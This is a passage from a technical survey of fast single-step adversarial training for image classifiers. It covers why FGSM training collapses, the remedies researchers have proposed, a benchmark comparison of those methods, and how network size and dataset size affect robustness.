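Each entry of $v(y)$ is 1 or −1, so the pattern changes every pixel value by $\beta$. It is very easy to learn, but whether it survives an attack depends on how $\beta$ compares with the attacker's budget $\epsilon$. They trained networks with FGSM at several values of both:

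| Strength of the pattern | What the network did |
|---|---|
| Much weaker than the budget | Ignored the pattern, with robustness about the same as on ordinary images |
| Close to the budget | Collapsed, even at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, where ordinary images caused no collapse |
| Much stronger than the budget | Classified robustly using the pattern alone |

When the pattern's strength $\beta$ is close to the attack's size $\epsilon$, an attack can weaken the pattern so much that the network also needs information from the picture. To see which features the networks used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them on images without patterns and on images with the pattern of a different class. With $\beta$ at 8/255 and $\epsilon$ at 6/255, a network trained without attacks relied only on the pattern, while a PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the picture. An FGSM-trained network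 also used both until about epoch 8, when its robustness collapsed and it began to rely only on the pattern.

The curvature of the loss rose early in both PGD and FGSM training. With PGD it soon levelled off, but with FGSM it kept rising until it was about 100 times as high. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that the network becomes more nonlinear to combine the two kinds of features, and that this disables FGSM as a side effect. Once the attack is harmless, the training loss no longer favours the harder, more robust features, and the network stops using them.

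They tested the first step of this explanation by removing everything in each picture that overlapped with the patterns, so the network no longer had to separate the two sources of information. Curvature stayed low, and no combination of $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ they tried produced a collapse.

These experiments show that features in the data can cause catastrophic overfitting. The evidence that they normally do so is weaker, because ordinary images don't contain such convenient patterns. However, curvature followed a similar course on unmodified CIFAR-10. Removing fine detail from those images also prevented the collapse at 8/255, raising robust accuracy after FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%, but robust accuracy stayed at 0.0% at 16/255.

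### Label signals in the attack

Another explanation is that the label information is in the adversarial change rather than the image. Zhao and colleagues compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training images so that the trained network gives a chosen label whenever the trigger appears. They argue that in single-step training, FGSM itself supplies weak triggers, and the network develops a separate pathway for recognising them.

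The main evidence for the trigger explanation is that the penalty on shared perturbations prevented the collapse at 16/255. But the CIFAR-10 network trained with the penalty had only 14.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. The penalty also affects the network's gradients more generally, so it could have worked for reasons unrelated to triggers.

Other measurements don't fit a simple trigger. In a stable network, Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations for different classes formed separate groups. After the collapse, the groups overlapped, although a trigger should make the classes easier to tell apart. They interpret the overlap as a sign of the separate pathway. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw a similar change. Before the collapse, FGSM perturbations partly matched the class patterns the researchers had added to the images. Afterwards, the perturbations looked like fine-grained noise and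 no longer matched those patterns, even though the network now relied on them.

The random-label test by He and colleagues remains the clearest evidence that collapsed networks use label information in perturbations. The effect was much weaker in the network trained at the standard budget of 8/255 than in the one trained at 16/255, so label signals seem less important at the standard budget. Both networks had already collapsed, so the test can't show whether using this information caused the collapse or developed afterwards.

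### Drift that the training loss does not resist

Pan asks why training doesn't correct the collapse once it begins. During training, Pan kept a running average of the weights, and these averaged weights stayed robust through the collapse, with 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. Along this line, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value.

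Pan concludes that the weights drift at random in directions that barely affect the training loss. Nothing pushes them back, so they eventually leave the robust region. Averaging tends to cancel random movements, which would explain why the averaged weights stay robust for longer.

The flat path is a useful finding, although 7.5% may understate the change. Pan trained with smoothed labels, which give some probability to the wrong classes, so even a perfect fit would leave a loss of more than 1.4. A small percentage of the total loss can therefore be a larger share of the loss that training can still remove.

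The claim that the drift is random is less convincing, at least for plain FGSM. Pan reports that the drift there has a persistent bias and eventually shifts the average weights too, so resetting the weights to their average didn't reliably rescue training. The bias suggests that training pushes the weights in that direction. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results also suggest this, because the FGSM loss of their four-filter network fell after the collapse. Pan's experiment explains why the training loss does so little to prevent the drift, but probably not what starts it.

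The damage is also spread widely through the network. Pan took the groups of weights that had changed most and reset them to their values before the collapse. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network. The spread of the damage may be why Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to a single filter in deep networks.

### Loss of features shared between classes

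In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose that the network forgets features that several classes share. For example, both cars and trucks have wheels, so wheels help distinguish them from animals but not from each other.

To measure how much classes shared features, Wei and colleagues recorded each last-layer feature's contribution to the correct class's logit on attacked images. They averaged these contributions for each class, calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of classes, and added up the positive values. The score can't exceed 90 with ten classes, and it was only 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10.

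This doesn't show that losing shared features causes the collapse. Wei and colleagues also found low scores in ordinary training, so the low score may be typical of networks without robustness. In PGD training, the score fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the last, but robust accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 42.5%. A network can evidently lose much of its reliance on shared features and stay fairly robust. For single-step training, Wei and colleagues compared only three checkpoints, too few to tell whether the features or the robustness disappeared first.

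This result fits the account of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, in which the network stops using robust features after the attack has become ineffective. Pan's flat path also fits that account, since losing robustness would barely change the training loss once the attack was disabled. How the process begins is the least certain part, because nobody has identified which features of ordinary images make the curvature grow.

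### How the three failures are related

Researchers often discuss label leaking, gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting together, but the terms describe different kinds of things:

| Term | What it describes | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Label leaking | A symptom in test results | Compare one-step attacks that use the true label with attacks that do not |
| Gradient masking | A mechanism that makes attacks fail | Find harmful changes that the gradient-based attack missed |
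| Catastrophic overfitting | An event during training | Track accuracy under one-step and multi-step attacks over time |

Catastrophic overfitting involves gradient masking almost by definition. Pan counts a collapse only if accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%. In that case, there must be harmful perturbations that the full FGSM step misses. The masking is often only partial. In *SORA*, a shorter step along the same gradient still fooled the network. PGD can also usually find harmful perturbations because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

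The masking occasionally defeats PGD too. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added class patterns to images from 100 ImageNet classes, PGD could not find adversarial examples after the collapse, but AutoAttack showed that the networks were not robust. One of Pan's collapsed networks, trained with a more elaborate single-step method, had 25.6% accuracy under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. A multi-step attack therefore usually detects catastrophic overfitting but can miss it.

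Gradient masking can occur without catastrophic overfitting or label leaking. For example, a defence that rounds pixel values masks gradients from the start, with no collapse in robustness during training and no label encoded in the attack's perturbation. Masking can also develop during training without label leaking, as it did in the MNIST networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with predicted labels.

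Label leaking can occur without catastrophic overfitting in a network that was never robust to multi-step attacks, because it has no such robustness to lose. Label leaking can also be slight, as in the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues, for which nobody reported a sudden loss of robustness.

It is harder to establish whether catastrophic overfitting can occur without label leaking. If the attack merely becomes harmless, accuracy under FGSM should rise to about the level of clean accuracy. If accuracy under FGSM rises well above that level, the perturbation must be helping the network. In one of the collapsed networks of Zhao and colleagues, clean accuracy was 80.8% and accuracy under FGSM was 76.6%, so a harmless attack could account for most of the result. But to rule out label leaking, researchers would have to compare attacks with and without the true label on the same network,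 before and after its collapse.

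## Methods that keep single-step training robust

Single-step training collapses when its one gradient step stops finding harmful changes to the input. Researchers have tried to prevent this by altering the starting point or length of the step, the training loss, the label information in the attack, or the weights themselves. In small networks trained at 8/255, the best of these methods come within about half a percentage point of multi-step training's accuracy under AutoAttack and train in less than half the time. But they usually have lower clean accuracy, and the evidence at larger perturbation budgets is much weaker.

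### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues' random start was one of the earliest remedies. They attributed its success to more diverse training examples, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that PGD-10 training worked just as well when they confined its examples to the corners of the box (50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% without the restriction). They argue instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation smaller, which makes FGSM's linear approximation more accurate. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did almost as well as FGSM with a random start (45.35% and 45.60%).

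Two experiments support this explanation. For 512 test images, Andriushchenko and Flammarion set some coordinates of each FGSM change to zero and left the rest unchanged. The largest change to any coordinate stayed the same, but the linear approximation became more accurate as the overall length fell. They also found that a random start can make training worse if the attack doesn't need it. PGD-2 training with steps of 4/255 reached 48.43% when the attack started from the original image and 45.06% when it started from a random point. Doubling the step length raised the random-start result to 48.07%.

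A random start only postpones the collapse. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, found that plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 collapsed at epoch 20 and random-start training at epoch 74. The collapse comes earlier with a larger perturbation budget, and 30-epoch random-start runs on CIFAR-10 already failed at 10/255. On SVHN, a dataset of street-level photos of house numbers, random starts failed even at 8/255, and all five runs ended with no robustness to PGD. Stopping before the collapse preserves some robustness but doesn't close the gap to multi-step training. With early stopping at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, random-start FGSM reached 22.24% robust accuracy and PGD-10 reached 30.65%.

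### Changing the starting point

If shorter changes were the whole answer, N-FGSM should fail. De Jorge and colleagues introduced this method in 2022, and it uses longer changes than plain FGSM. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, describe it as FGSM with a stronger perturbation and no clipping to the budget. The training image is

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big),$$

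where every coordinate of $\eta$ is a random number between $-k\epsilon$ and $k\epsilon$, with $k$ greater than 1. Suppose the noise goes up to 16/255 and the step is 8/255. A pixel value can then move by as much as 24/255, and the typical change is about 12/255, half as much again as in plain FGSM.

N-FGSM may work well because it keeps all of the noise in the training image. The network has to classify very noisy images, which should discourage filters that amplify noise, such as the Laplace-like filter that destroyed local linearity in a small network.

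Jia and colleagues replaced the noise with information from earlier attacks. They had noticed that PGD-2 training did not collapse in 110 epochs, and PGD-2 is simply FGSM that starts from a point found by an earlier gradient step. Computing that earlier step takes another pass through the network, so they reused changes that training had already produced. One version stores the change $\delta$ for every training image and starts from it in the next epoch:

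$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \Pi\big(\delta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \delta_{\text{old}}, y))\big).$$

Over many epochs, this works like a slow multi-step attack on each image, although the model's weights change between steps. Another version starts from the change made to an unrelated image in the previous batch. The most elaborate version keeps a decaying sum of the gradient signs from all earlier epochs and uses it to choose the next starting point.

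They also penalized the squared difference between the network's outputs at the starting point and at the finished adversarial example, which makes the output change less along the step. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.47% with starts from the previous batch, 47.94% with starts from the previous epoch and 49.00% with the decaying sum. All three versions trained for 73 minutes and none collapsed.

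### Penalising misaligned gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign penalty acts directly on the loss surface. Training minimises the usual FGSM loss plus $\lambda(1 - A)$, where $A$ is the alignment between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point nearby, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Minimising the penalty requires differentiating an expression that already contains gradients, which makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM.

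The CIFAR-10 results below are accuracies under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts, without early stopping. The training and test budgets are the same:

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

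At 8/255, PGD-2 is the better choice. It is slightly more robust than FGSM with GradAlign and needs three passes per batch, while FGSM with GradAlign takes about as long as six passes. GradAlign is more useful at 16/255, where PGD-2 training is unreliable, with results that varied by 14 points between runs. FGSM with GradAlign didn't collapse even at 32/255.

GradAlign prevented the collapse but still trailed ten-step training (PGD-10) by more than four points at 16/255, and by ten points on SVHN at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also chose $\lambda$ using the test sets, which may slightly inflate GradAlign's results. The penalty did not help where plain FGSM was already stable. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy was 30.5% with the penalty and 30.6% without it.

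Other methods avoid the extra differentiation by comparing the network's outputs instead of its gradients. GAT penalises differences between the outputs for clean and adversarial images. NuAT puts these differences for a whole batch into a matrix and penalises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

### Removing label information from the attack

A collapsed network can use label information in the FGSM perturbation. Gui and colleagues saw a sign of this in a random-start training run that collapsed at epoch 91. After the collapse, FGSM turned most of the misclassified training images into correctly classified ones. When the researchers attacked only the images that the network already classified correctly, training became more stable, but the network was less robust than when they attacked every image.

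LIET (2025), the method introduced in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, attacks every image but tries to keep the label out of the result. It begins by computing a pattern for each class $c$ from a plain grey image:

$$q_c = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_{\text{grey}}, c)\big).$$

A grey image contains nothing to recognise, so these patterns differ only because of the labels. For a training image of class $y$, LIET adds or subtracts $q_y$ with equal probability and computes the FGSM gradient at the resulting point. In the earlier example of ships and frogs, FGSM always moved ships one way along a fixed pattern and frogs the other way. Randomly adding or subtracting $q_y$ first should make the direction of the step harder to predict from the label.

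The patterns take little computation because LIET updates them only once every ten batches on CIFAR-10. LIET also replaces part of each pattern with random noise and penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for the clean and adversarial images. The penalty alone could make the loss surface smoother, so LIET's good results don't prove that label information causes the collapse.

### Adapting the length of the step

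A fixed-length step can overshoot a peak in the loss and land at a harmless point. *SORA* (2026) estimates where the peak is and adjusts the step length accordingly.

Let $g$ be the gradient at the start of the step and $p = \mathrm{sign}(g)$ its direction. The slope of the loss along $p$ is $\|g\|_1$ at the start. After a step of length $\alpha$, the gradient is $g'$ and the slope is $p^\top g'$. The ratio of the two slopes is

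$$r = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

If the loss is linear, $r$ is 1. If the loss is quadratic, the slope falls at a constant rate and reaches zero after a distance of

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-r}.$$

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the loss is $0.1 + 0.2t(8-t)$. Its slope is 1.6 at $t = 0$ and 0.8 at $t = 2$, so $r$ is 0.5. The formula gives $2/(1-0.5) = 4$, where the loss peaks. Plain FGSM would go to $t = 8$, where the loss is as low as at the start.

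SORA gets $g'$ almost for free, because the backward pass that updates the weights can also supply it. That pass comes after the attack, so SORA uses the result for the next batch. It keeps a running average $v$ of the ratio and sets the maximum step to

$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(2\epsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big),$$

or to $2\epsilon$ if $v$ is 1 or more. Each coordinate then moves by a random amount between zero and $\alpha^*$ from a random starting point. Like N-FGSM, SORA does not clip the result to the budget.

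At a budget of 8/255, the maximum step stays at $2\epsilon$ as long as $v$ is above about 0.68. $v$ stayed above this level for nearly all of training on CIFAR-10, so the adjustment made little difference. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images of tissue, SORA changed the step length repeatedly and reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. Without the estimated step length, SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. SORA's lead over N-FGSM was smaller on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA reached 18.56% and N-FGSM 15.52%.

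All the methods in this comparison used the same settings on every dataset, so it tests how well they work without tuning. This matters for methods meant to save computation, but it may understate what the competitors could do. SORA's developers searched for better settings for each competitor, but found either none that worked well on PathMNIST or only settings that did much worse on other datasets. On PathMNIST, SORA's robustness looks about ten points higher under PGD-10 than under AutoAttack, so the PGD results alone would be too optimistic.

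### Resetting the weights to their running average

*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) had already combined weight averaging with a penalty that limits how quickly the network's output can change with its input. Pan later proposed using the average to rescue training once a collapse begins. After every batch, the running average $\bar\theta$ moves slightly towards the current weights:

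$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar\theta + 0.0005\,\theta.$$

The average therefore mostly reflects the last few epochs and often stays robust for some time after the current weights have collapsed. Pan's rule checks accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images after each epoch. If accuracy has dropped more than eight points below its best value so far, the rule replaces the current weights with the average and training continues. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and there can be at most five. The rule needs no extra computation if the training procedure already includes these checks.

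Pan chose a threshold of eight points because healthy runs never dropped more than 6.5 points below their best, while the first bad epoch of every observed collapse was at least 9.6 points below. In one run, this threshold led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. With a threshold of ten, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the same run ended at 7.94%.

The reset doesn't work well with plain FGSM because the average gradually loses its robustness too. Training with resets reached only 38.34%. Pan therefore designed a new single-step method to use with the reset. It trains on clean images and penalises differences between their logits and those of the adversarial images. One of its penalties is the nuclear norm from NuAT. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and ended below 8% under AutoAttack.

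All four runs with resets stayed robust, but only one of them triggered any resets. The other three show that the rule doesn't reset healthy runs, but they don't test whether it can rescue one that collapses. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The run that needed resets gives better evidence that resetting works, because a single reset at a fixed epoch chosen in advance also rescued it, with a final accuracy of 49.99%.

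The rule can also miss a failure. One run without resets kept 59.2% accuracy on the validation images under PGD-10, while its accuracy on the test images fell to 25.6% under PGD-50, so a check based on validation accuracy would not have triggered a reset.

### The FastAT Benchmark

The papers behind these methods use different networks, schedules and attacks, so their scores are hard to compare. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained them all for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and data augmentation. They used 18-layer residual networks, a budget of 8/255 and no extra training images. They ran each method three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes.

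The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation between runs, and training time in seconds:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 7,027 | 28,573 |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 6,954 | 28,575 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 2,937 | 15,309 |
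| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 2,605 | 11,463 |
| Prior-guided start | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 2,647 | 11,200 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 5,612 | 35,944 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 1,941 | 8,163 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 1,902 | 8,129 |
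| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 1,996 | 8,109 |

LIET was within 0.5 points of PGD with averaged weights on all three datasets and took between a third and two fifths of the time. N-FGSM was 2.7 points behind on CIFAR-10 but only one point behind on Tiny-ImageNet, in less than a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than PGD with averaged weights and was less robust.

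NuAT was the most robust single-step method on CIFAR-10 but one of the least robust on the other two datasets. Pan later traced a similar failure to the strength of the nuclear-norm penalty. With the penalty strength that worked on CIFAR-10, Pan's own method reached only 11.20% on CIFAR-100, where it needed a much weaker penalty. A good result on CIFAR-10 is therefore not enough to recommend a method for harder datasets.

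AutoAttack scores and training times also leave out some drawbacks. Prior-guided starts need memory for the stored changes, and on Tiny-ImageNet they used 18.6 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for plain FGSM. On CIFAR-100, LIET's clean accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 57.6% for PGD with averaged weights. The prior-guided method was closer to PGD on both measures there, with 56.6% clean accuracy.

Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so they had a stake in the outcome. They published their code and settings, which makes the results easier to check.

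### How checkpoint selection and averaging change the ranking

Pan and Yao tested the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on a small validation set, rather than the final one. If a method collapsed during training, they could still test a checkpoint from before the collapse, which helps explain why plain FGSM scored 37.28% and not zero.

Weight averaging also protects methods that collapse. According to Pan, the current weights collapsed in 11 CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark's published records. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of these runs and stayed robust to the end of training in the other seven. The benchmark's result for plain FGSM therefore reflects what a user could get with averaging and careful selection, which is much better than plain FGSM training alone.

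Choosing a checkpoint by its PGD-10 accuracy can also favour the wrong one, because a collapsed network may mask its gradients well enough to withstand a ten-step attack. This probably happened with ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy averaged 50.7% under PGD-10 (standard deviation 3.5 points) but 32.5% under AutoAttack (standard deviation 25.3 points). Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce those AutoAttack figures.

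Averaging helps PGD training for a different reason. PGD doesn't collapse at this budget, but it is prone to robust overfitting, which averaging reduces. In the benchmark, averaging raised PGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49%. Pan and Yao state that they applied averaging to every method, yet they list PGD both with and without it, so the 44.33% result is evidently an exception. Five of the single-step methods in the table exceed 44.33%, but comparing them with that result would be unfair because they used averaging.

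The six-point gain may also be unusually large. In a similar comparison by LIET's developers, averaging raised PGD from 48.68% to 50.26%. Averaging helps most where training is unstable or overfits, so it can change the ranking even when every method uses it, although Pan and Yao argue that using the same averaging for every method gives none of them an advantage.

### How close single-step training comes

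Pan's method with resets slightly improves on the best single-step results in the benchmark. Pan followed the same protocol and compared the new scores with the published ones:

| Accuracy under AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

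A CIFAR-10 run took 1.05 hours, about half as long as a PGD run. The reset rule never took effect in the reported runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so those scores come entirely from the new training method. Pan tried several penalty strengths for each dataset and reported the AutoAttack accuracy of each, which could explain part of a lead as small as 0.25 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the method's clean accuracy averaged 79.7%, compared with 82.4% for PGD with averaged weights.

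At 8/255 and with networks of this size, single-step training is now about as robust as PGD training, though it usually loses a few points of clean accuracy. This does not hold at larger budgets. LIET's developers also trained at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where LIET reached 25.2% under AutoAttack and PGD training with averaged weights reached 25.1%, but LIET's clean accuracy was 52.7%, 18 points below PGD's. NuAT and the prior-guided start, which nearly matched PGD at 8/255, both fell to about 0.1% under AutoAttack. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that single-step training loses more clean accuracy as the budget grows.

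A method that works in a small network can also fail in a larger one. LIET's developers trained a 28-layer wide residual network once with each method at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the prior-guided start reached only 1.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, down from 26.8% in the 18-layer network. LIET and N-FGSM avoided this collapse, and both stayed above 27%. There was no PGD run for comparison, so the results don't show whether any of the methods matched multi-step training.

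Pan tested the reset rule only at a budget of 8/255 and only in 18-layer networks. SORA's developers tested it on several architectures, including wide residual networks and transformers, but the benchmark does not include it. On full-size ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a 50-layer network with GradAlign at budgets up to 6/255. GradAlign did no better there than plain FGSM, and they did not train a PGD network for comparison.

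## Model capacity, training data and clean accuracy

Small networks trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images reach about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, whether the training attack takes one step or ten. The best published models exceed 73%. Most of that difference comes from larger networks and training sets up to thousands of times the original size. Even these models are less accurate on ordinary images than the best classifiers trained without attacks.

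### Separating boxes instead of points

An ordinary classifier only has to put each training image on the correct side of its decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, while a robust classifier also has to keep the whole box of allowed changes around that image on the same side.

Suppose images have two values, with ships at (0, 0.5) and (6, 0.5) and a frog at (3, −0.5). A horizontal line at height zero separates them. With a perturbation budget of 1, each point becomes a square with sides of length 2. The squares don't overlap, so a robust classifier is possible, but its boundary can't be a straight line. The ships' squares contain the points (0, −0.5) and (6, −0.5), and the frog lies halfway between them, so any line with both ships' squares on one side has the frog on that side too. The boundary has to pass below the ships' squares and rise over the frog's.

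If the row continues, with ships and frogs alternating every three units, the horizontal line still separates all the points, but the boundary around the squares needs another bend for each new point. Mądry and colleagues use a similar picture to argue that robust classification needs a network with more capacity, one that can represent more complicated functions.

A counting argument makes this more precise. The VC dimension of a type of network is the size of the largest set of points to which it can assign two labels in every possible combination. Some networks with about $n$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ points. A stronger requirement is that the network can be correct throughout a Euclidean ball around each of $n$ points, for every arrangement in which the balls don't touch. In $d$ dimensions, a flat surface can split a tight cluster of $d$ points in general position into any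 two groups. Two large balls on opposite sides of that surface can each cover one group, because a large ball looks almost flat from close by. A network that labels both balls correctly therefore also splits the cluster in that way. With two balls for each of $n/2$ clusters, the network can label $nd/2$ points in every combination, so its VC dimension is at least $nd/2$. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, that is 77 million points instead of 50,000.

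The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows only a little faster than its number of weights times its number of layers, so at a fixed depth this requires many more weights. But the argument assumes that the network must fit every arrangement and every labelling, while real images of one class resemble each other. The argument is also weaker for the boxes used in most of this research. A single coordinate is always enough to separate two boxes of the same size that don't touch, so the same construction gives a factor that grows only with the logarithm of $d$.

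### Experiments with network size

To test the effect of capacity, Mądry and colleagues began with a very small MNIST network that had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled its size and trained each version on clean digits, FGSM examples or PGD examples, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The smallest networks learned to classify clean digits, but after PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. A constant answer makes sense under the training objective, because a network that gives each digit a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3, and no attack can raise it. As the networks grew, the loss on the PGD examples used in training fell.

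On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version whose main layers were ten times as wide:

| Training images | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Clean | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | Narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | Narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD-7 | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

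Extra width did not fix FGSM training. With PGD training, it mainly recovered clean accuracy lost to robust training. Clean accuracy rose by 7.9 points, but accuracy under PGD-20 rose by only 2.1. Accuracy under attack was 55% of clean accuracy for the narrow network and 52% for the wide one.

Later training methods gained more from size. RobustBench lists two methods from 2021 that researchers applied to several networks, one with a million artificially generated images and the other with 100 million. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

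| Network | 1 million generated images | 100 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| 28 layers, 10 times standard width | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| 70 layers, 16 times standard width | 64.20% | 66.10% |
| 106 layers, 16 times standard width | 64.58% | – |

The methods differ in more than the number of images, so only comparisons within a column are fair. Going from the smallest network to the 70-layer one added about 7.5 points in both columns. Increasing the depth from 70 layers to 106 added only 0.4.

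Kurakin and colleagues varied the size of Inception v3 on ImageNet by multiplying the number of filters in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2. They trained each size with and without step l.l. examples. Clean accuracy rose with size, so they measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy.

The ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy was highest at an intermediate model size without adversarial training. In adversarially trained models, it kept rising with size and approached 1 for one-step attacks at twice the normal size. Under iterative attacks, it usually rose with size too but never came close to 1. Making the network deeper had a similar effect. With two extra Inception blocks, accuracy under step l.l. at 8/255 rose from 74.5% to 75.6%, and adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 0.6 points instead of 0.8.

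A ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy above 1 means that the attack is faulty. An attacker can always leave the image unaltered, so true robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The FGSM-trained network that leaked labels had a ratio of 1.16 at 8/255. A ratio just below 1 doesn't prove robustness either, because larger networks may be better at weakening the one-step attack used in training.

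Removing capacity from a trained network can also reduce robustness. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, study pruning, which deletes most of a network's connections. Pruning can often remove 90% of them without noticeably lowering clean accuracy, but robust accuracy drops sharply as more are removed. Feng and colleagues argue that moderate pruning can help by limiting how fast the output changes with the input. Heavy pruning, however, leaves weight matrices that amplify some input changes far more than others. The damage may therefore depend partly on which connections remain, as well as how many.

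### Why robustness can need more images

A large enough network can learn to correctly classify every allowed perturbation of its training images and still fail on perturbed versions of new images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning, even in a very simple setting.

The main model has two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and an input is $x = y\mu + \text{noise}$. Each of the $d$ entries of $\mu$ is typically about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$. Each coordinate alone gives very little information about the label, but all $d$ together give a lot. If the constant of proportionality is small enough, a linear classifier can achieve high accuracy from a single labelled example by using that example, multiplied by its label, as its weights.

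Those weights are mostly noise. As with the ship-and-frog classifier, the attack lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which here is roughly $0.8\,\epsilon\sigma d$. The score for a typical input is only about $d$, so for large $d$ the attack wins. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. To keep the attack's effect below $d$, the classifier therefore needs a number of examples of the order of

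$$\epsilon^2\sigma^2 \;\propto\; \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no training algorithm or type of model can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so training on such images would require about seven times as many examples at the same perturbation budget in this theoretical model.

Photographs don't follow this model, and the result depends on the assumed noise. For a second model with two-valued pixels, Schmidt and colleagues show that thresholding the input removes most of the need for extra examples. This finding matches the thresholds that Mądry and colleagues found in their robust MNIST network, and helps explain why MNIST is much easier to defend than CIFAR-10.

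### Robust overfitting

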